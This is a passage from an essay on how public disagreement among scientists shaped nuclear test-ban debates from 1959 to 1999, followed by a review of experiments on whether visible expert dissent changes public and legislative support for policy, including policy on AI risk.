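The Soviets also objected that the Benioff seismograph, which the Americans had used to record the new test data, was not the instrument the experts had specified in 1958. The Americans considered it the best available for the purpose. In the second week the scientists discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report differed, so each side had been reading a specification that suited its own equipment. The Americans quickly built a seismograph to the specification as the Soviets read it, and installed it in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack. When a small earthquake occurred within hours, the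 new instrument showed the first motion much less clearly than the one beside it. The Soviets then made what was by now a legal argument, with little bearing on what the instruments could detect: they still maintained that the Hardtack data were irrelevant because the instruments did not match the specification exactly.

### The decoupling theory

The Americans also brought a theory that worried most of them more than the earthquake counts did. Edward Teller had asked colleagues to look for ways to cheat, and Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist and his co-author on the fallout book, found one. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls is so low that the rock springs back instead of being crushed, and the tremor is much weaker. Latter and his co-workers calculated that this *decoupling* could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. By that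 estimate, monitors could miss a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Hans Bethe, one of the best-known supporters of a test ban, presented the theory in Geneva together with Latter, who opposed a ban. Bethe had to withdraw calculations he had presented at the 1958 conference, which had seemed to prove that such concealment was impossible. He later wrote that he felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. His support is good evidence that the ban's opponents had not simply made the theory up. But he had been just as sincere in 1958, when he was wrong, so his willingness to argue against his own cause did not guarantee that he was right.

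The Soviet scientists first replied that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent it. Barth writes that the Soviets dismissed the theory as speculation. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed most of the American scientists, report that the Soviets eventually accepted the calculations and objected only that nobody had shown the method would work in practice. This objection was reasonable, because the British tests, which tended to confirm the theory, had used only small charges of TNT, and the Americans set off their first experimental charge the day before the meeting ended. The group never discussed whether a country could dig such an enormous hole in secret.

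### Why the scientists failed to agree

The group agreed on almost nothing except a list of possible technical improvements. Each delegation wrote its own conclusions. The British agreed with the Americans on most points, but not on magnitude or the number of equivalent earthquakes.

There was too little data to settle the disagreement. Both lines were based on a handful of explosions, all in Nevada, and the main ones were in the same volcanic rock, tuff. American scientists later found that a test in loose sediment gave a signal about one-seventh as strong as one in tuff, while a test in granite gave one about twice as strong as in tuff, so neither line could have held everywhere.

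The scientists had also never agreed on how to revise their findings. Fisk thought that new measurements naturally replaced old estimates. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and dismissed the American reading of the new data as mere "views". His position was understandable, because a government that had accepted a certain number of foreign-staffed posts on the basis of the report would not want to renegotiate after each new experiment. The Americans were also inconsistent. Bethe argued that scientists understood the instruments better than they had in 1958, but doubted that the future control commission's experts would know any more. The procedure had some features of what mediators now call *joint fact-finding*, in which opposing parties examine the same evidence together, but it included no agreed way to handle unexpected results.

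National instructions made compromise harder still. The American scientists had orders to update the estimates. Jacobson and Stein infer that the Soviet scientists could not sign anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. The day before the meeting opened, the new Secretary of State, Christian Herter, said that a comprehensive ban would be difficult to accept if American scientists found the instruments inadequate. The Soviet Union could therefore lose the treaty it wanted if its scientists admitted that seismographs were inadequate.

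Robert Gilpin, in his 1962 book *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, blamed Soviet tactics, writing that the Soviets had used "specious scientific arguments" against the American data and then retreated to "contrived technicalities". Barth disagrees. He finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and concludes that the science was uncertain enough to support both readings. He also observes that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans differed widely about a test ban.

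Gilpin's description fits the quarrel over the seismograph, where the Soviets ignored a direct comparison. It fits the magnitude dispute less well, because the British also doubted the American figures. It also doesn't explain why Soviet scientists had been much more flexible a year earlier. Scoville recalls that in 1958, after seeing data from more than 200 observations, they gave up their own estimates of how far the sound of an explosion carries. Accepting Western data brought a treaty closer in 1958 but would have pushed one further away in 1959. Elsewhere in his book, Gilpin wrote that the Russians were "no more political" than the Americans, which is closer to Barth's view.

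The Americans had extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936 to estimate that the Soviet Union had about 600 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4. In 1962, with better data, they cut the estimate to 170. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) therefore rejects as erroneous the American claim that the 1958 experts had badly understated the difficulty of detecting tests. The correction does not show that the Soviet position was right, because it concerned how often earthquakes happen, not how strongly bombs shake the ground.

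When the United States took these results to Geneva in 1962, it did not ask for another joint technical group, because officials now doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in one. American scientists instead explained the data informally to delegates from the eight countries that had recently joined the talks and belonged to neither bloc. The delegates were sceptical at first, but Jacobson and Stein report that the scientists gradually won their confidence.

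## Did rival testimony weaken the case for a test ban?

On 5 August 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments signed a limited test ban in Moscow. It forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it didn't cover underground tests, which their scientists had argued about in Geneva. The treaty still needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, so senators spent much of August listening to well-known physicists disagree about it.

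Supporters of a ban had relied heavily on scientific authority. In *Redefining Science* (2017), the historian Paul Rubinson argues that this became a weakness, because their case was harder to defend when equally qualified scientists disputed it. On his account, the dispute hurt both the ban and the scientists' image as objective experts. His dissertation, *Containing science*, adds that officials encouraged the conflict by promoting scientists who had technical objections to disarmament when others gave technical reasons for it.

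Rival testimony could have defeated the ban, narrowed it, or lowered trust in scientists. The evidence for these three effects differs a great deal.

### The scientists at the 1963 hearings

The hearings ran for eleven days between 12 and 27 August, according to the catalogue record of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), from the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives one account of the technical testimony. FAS supported the treaty and sent two witnesses, so its comments on the opposing side call for some caution.

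Four scientists made most of the technical case for the treaty. Harold Brown directed research and engineering at the Defense Department, and Herbert York had held that post before him. George Kistiakowsky had been President Eisenhower's science adviser. Norris Bradbury ran Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons. The main opponents were Edward Teller; Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission; and John Foster, who ran Livermore, the other weapons laboratory.

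A senator could not have settled the matter by comparing the witnesses' credentials, because the heads of the two weapons laboratories disagreed with each other, and so did York and Teller, who had both run Livermore in the 1950s.

Opponents said that the United States still needed atmospheric tests for four purposes. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the four scientists answered each claim.

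| Purpose of further tests | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|
| Build very powerful bombs, as the Soviet Union had | The United States could have built them in the 1950s and repeatedly chose not to. Smaller weapons destroyed more targets for the same resources. |
| Check that missile sites would survive an attack | The force was so large and varied that enough of it would survive. Soviet planners were at least as uncertain about their own sites. |
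| Develop a defence against ballistic missiles | The hard problems were radar, computing and telling warheads from decoys. Designers could develop the defensive warheads underground. |
| Make sure American warheads could get through a Soviet defence | Decoys and large salvos mattered too. Nobody would know the details of the Soviet defence, however many tests Americans ran. |

The two sides were closer on the facts than on their conclusions. McNamara conceded that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombs of tens of megatons, though he thought the United States was clearly superior below a few megatons. He also conceded that underground tests could not fully show whether a warhead would withstand a nearby blast. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much these gaps mattered, which depended on forecasts about the arms race and on how much risk a senator would accept.

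### Teller and missile defence

Missile defence took up more of the hearings than any other subject. Time's *Defense* quotes Teller's testimony that the ban's interference with it was "one of the most serious objections" to the treaty. He also thought there was a good chance that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had given Moscow a "decisive lead". Teller said Khrushchev had refused to sign in 1960 and was willing now because he had learned what he needed and wanted to stop Americans from learning the same.

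Brown replied that a defence had to spot incoming objects early, pick out the real warheads, track many targets at once and hit them, and that most of this had "little or nothing to do with further nuclear testing". York argued that attackers would always have a large advantage over defenders, and that the United States should therefore worry less about who was ahead in missile defence and more about getting its own missiles through.

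Senator Long asked Teller what would happen if the Soviets broke the treaty just long enough to test a finished defence. Teller answered that they could cancel the treaty in a day and set off 100 or 500 explosions the next week. If the results were good, he said, "they will have won the world", while Americans would be lucky to start meaningful tests within three months.

Kistiakowsky told senators that the treaty's 90 days' notice of withdrawal made little difference because a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop. His argument was good for a new weapon, but Teller had imagined a defence that the Soviets had already built and installed. McNamara came closer to answering Teller. He judged that any system the Soviets could deploy soon would probably be no better than Nike-Zeus, an American system that the Pentagon had rejected as inadequate. Senators could not independently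 check this because it rested on intelligence about Soviet weapons.

FAS reported that many senators "found themselves perplexed" by the apparent contradictions between scientists, and it put much of the blame on Teller. It said most of the scientists tried to stay within subjects they knew, while Teller also gave opinions on alliances and the defence of Europe. Several technical witnesses remarked that he had worked single-mindedly on bombs and not on complete systems such as a missile defence. This was a fair criticism, because knowing how to design a warhead does not make someone an authority on radar.

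FAS did not apply the test evenly. It praised York for saying that the nuclear dilemma had "no technical solution". York pointed out that a Soviet attack could have killed some millions of Americans in the early 1950s, tens of millions later in the decade, and perhaps 100 million by the mid-1960s, even though American weapons had kept improving. The figures were within York's expertise, but his conclusion that the answer had to lie outside science was as much a political judgement as Teller's views on alliances.

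Senators had to vote on the treaty in 1963 without knowing whether events would support the case against it. About a decade later, Scientific American's *The Great Test-Ban Debate* argued that events had tended to refute that case.

### Did the disagreement cost votes?

The Foreign Relations Committee recommended the treaty by 16 votes to 1, and on 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 to 19. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so 15 of its supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it.

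Teller's appearance before the full committee seems to have changed few minds. Vaccaro (1963) reported in a newspaper on 18 August, before that appearance, that the committee's chairman, William Fulbright, expected fewer than 20 votes against the test ban. Fulbright had a reason to sound confident, but his forecast was right. Teller had already testified to another subcommittee by then, so he may have reduced support for the ban earlier. Even so, Time's *Foreign Relations* judged that the outcome had never been in serious doubt, only the size of the majority.

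Fulbright responded to the conflicting testimony by counting witnesses. In the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty -Understandings* (1963), he told the Senate that every witness but one believed that the country was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. The exception was Teller, and Fulbright described the others as "of equal reputation and capacity". But the committee had chosen the witnesses, and FAS also listed Foster and Strauss as opponents, so his count overstated the witnesses' support for the treaty.

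Another senator gave a more revealing reason in the Congressional Record's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963). He felt that the administration had more or less forced the treaty on the Senate, and he resented it. But 86 countries had already signed, and he thought rejection would badly damage America's moral leadership. He would vote no only if a "preponderance of evidence" gave him a clear reason to. He saw none, so he would reluctantly vote yes. For a senator who reasoned like this, conflicting testimony helped the treaty, because Teller and Foster had to convince him that the evidence clearly favored their side.

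John Stennis, who chaired a subcommittee on military preparedness, put the burden of proof on the other side. In May he asked whether the country needed atmospheric tests to build a missile defence, to penetrate a Soviet one, and to be sure its missiles would survive a surprise attack. After long closed hearings, he decided that the treaty's military risks were unacceptable. His subcommittee's report warned of "serious—perhaps even formidable" disadvantages. Although the questions were technical, FAS noted that the report quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal.

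Other opponents raised objections that physicists could not have answered. Frank Lausche of Ohio listed many agreements that the Soviet Union had broken, from Poland to Cuba, and asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk what Americans could expect from another one. In the Congressional Record (1963) for 19 September, Lausche also predicted that the treaty would pass but said he would vote against it. Defenders of the treaty answered that serious Soviet breaches had been fairly rare since Stalin's death in 1953.

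Len Jordan of Idaho is the closest example of a senator whom rival experts pushed towards voting no. He compared his position to a layman's, and said he had read all the testimony he could and spoken at length with both Teller and Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the treaty. But the Congressional Record's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) shows that he based his case on the supporters' own testimony, which he thought was full of doubts about the treaty's benefits. He also said he would gladly have voted yes if the treaty had provided for adequate inspection. FAS observed that nobody at the hearings had offered a technical argument for on-site inspection of a ban that didn't cover underground tests.

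The evidence that rival testimony threatened to defeat the 1963 treaty is therefore very weak. The testimony may have lost the treaty a few votes, but distrust of the Soviet Union explains much of the opposition at least as well.

### Why the ban left out underground tests

The case that disagreement *narrowed* the ban is much better. Documents that Burr and Montford published show how it happened. In January 1959, soon after the Hardtack II data had cast doubt on detection, the AEC's new chairman, John McCone, urged Dulles to seek a ban on atmospheric tests only, with underground tests continuing until the detection problem was solved. Dulles refused because the Soviets could then blame the United States for the collapse of the talks. But by April, Eisenhower had made a similar proposal. Khrushchev rejected it, and the Americans raised the idea again in 1961 and 1962 before he accepted it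 in 1963. Barth also writes that the powers settled for a limited treaty because they had not agreed on how to detect small underground explosions.

By 1963, however, the science was no longer the main obstacle. FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported that detection had advanced considerably since 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how many times a year inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The Americans first asked for 20 visits, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. If inspectors chose sites at random, a single secret test would have had a one-in-five chance of being inspected. The Americans later came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev would accept no more than 3.

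No seismologist could have shown that five visits would deter cheating and three would not. Both sides also had reasons for their positions on inspections that had little to do with earthquakes. Eisenhower had wanted inspectors partly to open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

A deal on inspections might not have been enough for the Senate. In March 1963 Senator Frank Church said that opposition there was based on strategic concerns rather than the details of inspection, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*. Many of his colleagues thought that more tests might produce a decisive breakthrough and would make the country safer than a ban.

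Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who wanted a comprehensive ban, gave the weapons laboratories more of the responsibility. DeWitt (1983) recalls that Teller and Ernest Lawrence visited Eisenhower in 1957 and argued against stopping tests because the Soviets could cheat and American scientists needed about seven more years to develop "clean" bombs that would produce no fallout. Such bombs still did not exist in 1983. In DeWitt's view the laboratories "prevailed" in 1963, when the treaty let them continue testing underground. The 1957 meeting shows that the laboratories' leaders had access to the president, but not that they decided the outcome.

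Fallout probably pushed the governments towards a limited ban too. It was the public's most immediate reason to want an end to tests, and underground tests would produce very little of it. Strontium-90 in American milk rose from 14 picocuries per litre in May 1962 to 26 a year later. That was far below the official "acceptable" level of 200, but the rise was alarming in something that parents gave their children. Senator Vance Hartke told the Senate that the treaty would have served a useful purpose even if it lasted only a week, because it might save infants. Once a limited ban had dealt with the fallout, supporters of a comprehensive ban had to rely on arguments about the arms race, which fewer voters felt in their daily lives.

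Scientists who disagreed in public had helped create the demand for a ban, which is a difficulty for Rubinson's thesis. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits the British physicist Joseph Rotblat with increasing public outrage when his calculations showed that Washington had greatly understated the radioactivity from tests. If Rotblat, Pauling and Lewis had kept quiet so that the public heard only one view, that view would have been Strauss's assurance that fallout was harmless.

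### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

The limited treaty also came with conditions. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had still maintained that the country needed an energetic test programme "in all environments". Burr and Montford think that their opposition would have doomed any treaty in the Senate. The Chiefs eventually called the treaty's disadvantages acceptable, provided that the government adopted four safeguards:

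- a comprehensive programme of underground tests
- continued support for the weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better detection of other countries' tests

Kennedy repeated these commitments in a letter to the Senate's leaders, and his administration said that underground testing would expand beyond the level it had planned for 1964. Several witnesses warned that the treaty might speed up the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty did help both superpowers develop new weapons, because underground tests became routine.

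Rival testimony may have made it easier to win support for the safeguards, since senators who had heard Teller's warnings wanted reassurance. But the Chiefs had their own leverage, and there is no good evidence that they would have asked for less without that testimony. Almost no senator questioned the safeguards, though some of the pro-treaty scientists doubted that the treaty by itself required much extra activity.

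### The weapons laboratories and the 1999 vote

As seismologists got better at identifying small explosions, opponents of a comprehensive ban relied more on another technical argument, about aging nuclear warheads. Some scientists doubted that anyone could be sure old warheads still worked without exploding one occasionally.

The directors of the weapons laboratories influenced the debate over a test ban. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter was close to an agreement with the Soviet Union on a comprehensive ban. DeWitt describes how Energy Secretary James Schlesinger took Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore to Carter to argue against it, after which progress stopped. Agnew later said there was "no question" that they had influenced Carter with facts. This is Agnew's account of his own influence, but the timing is consistent with it.

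Batzel argued that the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing". DeWitt replied that if small changes in materials could make a proven bomb unreliable, the laboratories had chosen fragile designs. He argued that they had never seriously expected tests to end, so they had never needed to design bombs that later engineers could reproduce without testing. Both could be right if the existing designs were fragile but the laboratories could have replaced them with sturdier ones.

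The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The laboratories were to rely on computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments instead of explosions, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. On 7 October 1999 the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. They expressed confidence in the programme if Congress funded it fully, but said they could not guarantee that it would work indefinitely. Supporters of the treaty emphasised the directors' confidence, while opponents, including the committee's chairman, John Warner, emphasised the lack of a guarantee. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

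The experts who disagreed were the laboratory directors, who were cautious, and the many outside physicists, including 32 Nobel laureates, who urged the Senate to approve the treaty. Unlike Bradbury and Foster in 1963, the directors did not contradict one another. Senators drew opposite lessons from the same careful statement, so even complete agreement among the three directors would not have prevented a dispute about what their uncertainty meant for the vote.

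The testimony also came late. On 6 October Democracy Now! (1999) reported that both parties already accepted that the treaty lacked the votes. Senator Joseph Biden had told President Clinton that all 45 Democrats were ready to support it, but potential Republican support was disappearing. In the end, only four Republicans voted for it. Senators may have known about the directors' doubts before the hearing, so those doubts could still have influenced them, but party affiliation predicts the votes much better than the directors' testimony does.

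Better evidence on detection did not end the argument over whether a test ban could be verified. When George W. Bush ran for president, he attacked the treaty as impossible to verify, although Burr and Montford write that monitors could by then detect tests above one kiloton with "high probability".

The 1999 vote is therefore some evidence that expert doubt can help defeat a measure. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs' approval, a popular president and public worry about fallout in milk gave senators with doubts reasons to vote yes. Republicans with doubts in 1999 had few such reasons, and the directors' caution gave them a respectable reason to vote no.

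### Did senators trust scientists less afterwards?

Rubinson's claim about the scientists' image is the hardest to test because nobody appears to have measured how far senators trusted scientists before and after the 1963 hearings. FAS found many senators perplexed, but that is different from a loss of trust. Fulbright dismissed Teller by remarking that "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller", but kept relying on the other scientists.

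Some observers had stopped treating scientists as neutral well before the hearings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962), by a historian at Strategic Air Command, argued that both camps claimed scientific backing for positions that were "passionately political". He wrote that their political insights were no more reliable than anyone else's. His examples were Bethe and Teller, who both accepted that an underground cavity could muffle an explosion, though only Bethe trusted the Soviets to keep a treaty. The historian was right, although he had reason to welcome the point because his command operated the country's nuclear bombers and missiles.

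Scientists could not easily escape this problem by keeping quiet about their values. The published summary of *Redefining Science* says that the government treated moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional" and unscientific. Scientists who opposed tests on moral grounds could lose standing as experts, but if they kept to technical grounds, other scientists would answer with technical arguments of their own. That part of Rubinson's argument is persuasive and doesn't depend on how the Senate voted.

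But the larger fall in physicists' standing seems to have come later and for other reasons. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, treats the 1963 treaty as the high point of their influence. She cites a 1981 American Physical Society survey in which nuclear physicists agreed almost unanimously that their prestige had suffered greatly during the Vietnam War. They blamed the war and a wider suspicion of technology, though these were their own recollections and not a measure of public opinion. Some of President Richard Nixon's science advisers publicly opposed his plans for a missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and he abolished the advisory system that Eisenhower had built.

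## Does visible disagreement among experts change minds?

The physicists' quarrel in 1963 perplexed many senators, but all of them heard it, so nobody can know how they would have voted if the physicists had agreed. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments by telling one randomly assigned group that scientists agree and another that some dissent, then asking everyone the same questions. Nearly all the participants have been members of the public, and many of the experiments concern climate change.

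*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Hearing that even a small minority of scientists were sceptical made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and lowered their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume scientists agree until someone tells them otherwise. If they are right, an advocate gains little by showing that most experts agree with them, because support recovers only when almost no sceptics are heard.

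Pooled results suggest a smaller effect. Researchers usually report it as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If *d* is 0.5, the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 71 studies with nearly 63,000 participants, and some of those studies tested disagreement among experts. Disagreement clearly made a subject seem less certain (*d* = 0.41), but its effects on attitudes and on intentions to act were only −0.12 each. Guo and colleagues count the effect on attitudes as statistically significant and the effect on intentions as not, but both were borderline.

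The subject seems to matter too. Guo and colleagues describe one experiment in which disagreement had a negative effect when the topic was climate change but none when it was genetically modified food. In another, a story about conflicting views on whether vaccines cause autism reduced credibility. These results don't show whether people would treat AI more like climate change or modified food.

### From perceived agreement to support for a policy

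The usual explanation for these effects is the *gateway belief model*. Few people can check climate science for themselves, so they treat agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong the evidence is, as Rode and colleagues (2021) explain. The model has three steps:

1. A message changes how many scientists people think agree.
2. That changes what people believe about the problem and how much they worry about it.
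3. Those beliefs and worries change how far people support a policy.

A dissenting witness would set off the same steps in the opposite direction.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of the model's predictions, with 10,527 people recruited online, and reported it in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The table compares a group who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening with a group who read a control message.

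| Outcome | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The message substantially corrected people's idea of what scientists think but had very little effect on what they wanted governments to do. Većkalov and colleagues report that two earlier meta-analyses found a similar drop in effect, from 0.56 for perceived agreement to around 0.1 for attitudes.

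A third group in the 27-country test also read that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis. This did not increase worry or support for action any further. The researchers suggest that 88% may not have been high enough to convince people, which would fit Aklin and Urpelainen's result. But participants had already guessed about 84% on average, so they learned little from the message.

Supporters of the gateway model can cite *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019), which tested a consensus message on 6,301 Americans. The study found that the message increased support for action indirectly, by changing perceived agreement and then beliefs. This fits the 27-country result if the indirect effect is real but small. The indirect effect is harder to establish than the effect on perceived agreement because the researchers randomised only the message. People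 whose beliefs shifted more may also have differed in other ways that affected their support. Landrum and Slater note that critics have challenged the model's statistical methods, and that some researchers who tried to extend the work could not replicate its findings.

Another objection is that participants who have just read "97%" may repeat it, or give the answer they think the experimenter wants. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses data from both large experiments and finds evidence that people really did correct their views about what scientists think, though this is only the first step in changing their minds.

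Evidence is mixed on whether conservatives respond differently to messages about scientific consensus. Some earlier experiments found that these messages affected conservatives less than other people, while others found an equal or larger effect, and in one case the message backfired. In the 27-country test, right-leaning participants corrected their estimates slightly more, probably because their estimates had been further off. But that comparison measured how much agreement people perceived among scientists, not whether they supported action. Someone can accept that scientists agree about the climate and still oppose a carbon tax because of its cost, which consensus messages don't address.

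### What legislators do with expert opinion

Visible disagreement among experts could affect legislators more or less than it affects survey participants, because legislators have staff and more time, but also parties, donors and voters to answer to.

The most relevant experiment is by the political scientist Nathan Lee, who surveyed local and state policymakers in the United States. Political Science Now's *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?* reports that Lee gave a random selection of respondents a summary of expert views on a policy debate, then asked all respondents for their own position. Those who had read the summary were more likely to side with the experts, even when the experts contradicted the usual view in the respondent's party. When Lee later showed the summary to the others and asked them again, those who had agreed least with the experts changed their positions the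 most.

These results are more encouraging than the climate ones because Lee measured policy positions and found that they changed. The second part is weaker evidence than the first, since people who start furthest from the experts can move the most toward them, and participants may have guessed what the study was about from being asked twice. Lee also gave policymakers a summary of what the expert community thought, which a committee doesn't get when it hears one AI researcher on each side.

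Researchers have run field experiments with legislators too, but on other questions. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, ran a randomised trial on how state legislators use research in public discourse. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, tested whether such evidence and data made state legislators engage more with material about childhood adversity. A legislator can open an email or mention a study in public without changing a vote. No experiment, in the field or online, seems to have shown legislators or their staff a divided set of experts and measured what they then supported. The existing experiments on that question used samples of the public.

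Interviews suggest why the effect on votes might be small. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, people in the state legislature told researchers that political considerations, such as the effect on a member's district and who opposed the bill, often outweighed research, especially on controversial issues. One recalled that after budget cuts shrank the legislature's own research staff, "the people who were subject matter experts were the lobbyists now".

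The two parties in Congress also draw on different science. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, examined congressional documents and think-tank publications. According to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science*, these contained about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 scientific papers, and only 6.7% of the papers were cited by both parties. Earlier work from the same university found that Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in congressional committees (KRCU Public Radio, 2025). Citation counts cannot show whether a paper changed anyone's mind, since staff may look for a supporting paper after the member has decided. But they suggest that two members can each believe the science is on their side without reading any of the same papers.

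### Experiments on messages about AI

Researchers have begun to test how people judge arguments about AI risk, but no published experiment seems to test how disagreement among AI experts affects support for a law. The closest study of consensus messages is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments. Telling people that scientists agreed increased their support for AI research, but only indirectly, through perceived agreement and then more favourable beliefs and hope. This resembles the climate findings, though the message was about AI's benefits, not its dangers.

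In March 2026, researchers surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Among the few self-described experts, the only changes were decreases. People also became more confident, including those whose estimates did not change.

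So newcomers still moved towards the alarming view after hearing two sides. The result shows little more than that, because only 89 people gave matched answers and there was no comparison group. The participants had also chosen to attend, and 96% of them agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates.

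Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, whose organisations include an advocacy foundation and a campaign agency, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), argues that nearby harms, such as lost jobs, engage the public better than extinction does. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages moment by moment. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems and leaving catastrophe until last. Neither test covers a hearing in which a second expert replies that the catastrophe is very unlikely.

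AI seems to be less politically polarised than climate change. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They write that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue and that people know little about it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that Americans' political ideology predicts their view of AI scientists much less than their view of climate scientists. Expert opinion and visible disagreement among experts may therefore have more influence on people's views of AI while party positions are not yet fixed.

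There is even less data on officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, which recorded officials' views but cannot show how conflicting testimony would affect them.

### The cost of hiding disagreement

An advocate for a law on catastrophic AI risk would probably gain little by keeping sceptics off the panel. The other party can usually bring in its own witness, and the advocate could then lose more than they gained.

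*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 328 British adults read one of two versions of a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. One version sounded certain and the other admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more of their intention to get vaccinated (*d* = 0.34) and more trust in the government than those who had read the other.

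In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a fictitious statement from a health authority that a vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and then told them that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Giving a reason for the uncertainty did no apparent harm.

Both experiments tested hidden uncertainty, not hidden disagreement. It seems reasonable to infer that hidden disagreement would work the same way, because either way the audience finds out that someone made the evidence sound firmer than it was. Hiding a dispute may even be worse, since leaving out a known opponent looks deliberate.

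Admitting uncertainty also damages trust less than many advocates fear. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of them showed no clear effect either way, though most used made-up communicators. Stating uncertainty did slightly lower trust in the numbers themselves across the four experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by 0.34 overall but by only 0.15 when the uncertainty was given as a numerical range. A witness who says "between 1% and 5%" should therefore do better than one who says "about 3%, but it could be higher or lower".

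Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the listener's existing opinion also matters. They expected people who already agreed with the evidence to lose trust when a communicator expressed uncertainty about it. A careful witness may therefore disappoint a legislator who is already worried about AI.

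Disagreement among experts does more damage than stated uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found that disagreement among scientists never had a positive effect, while error ranges had positive effects or none. Guo and colleagues later pooled results and found that error ranges had a small negative effect on attitudes, but only three studies contributed to that estimate.

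*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which half the experts said that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and the other half denied it. People tended to trust these experts less than experts who all agreed that the link was uncertain, though the underlying evidence could be equally weak in both cases. Two witnesses on AI risk who expect to contradict each other might therefore keep more of the legislators' trust if they first agreed on a statement of what neither knows. Walter Selove's committee did roughly this in 1957, when it told Congress that both sides' favourite claims about fallout were true.

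### Manufactured doubt

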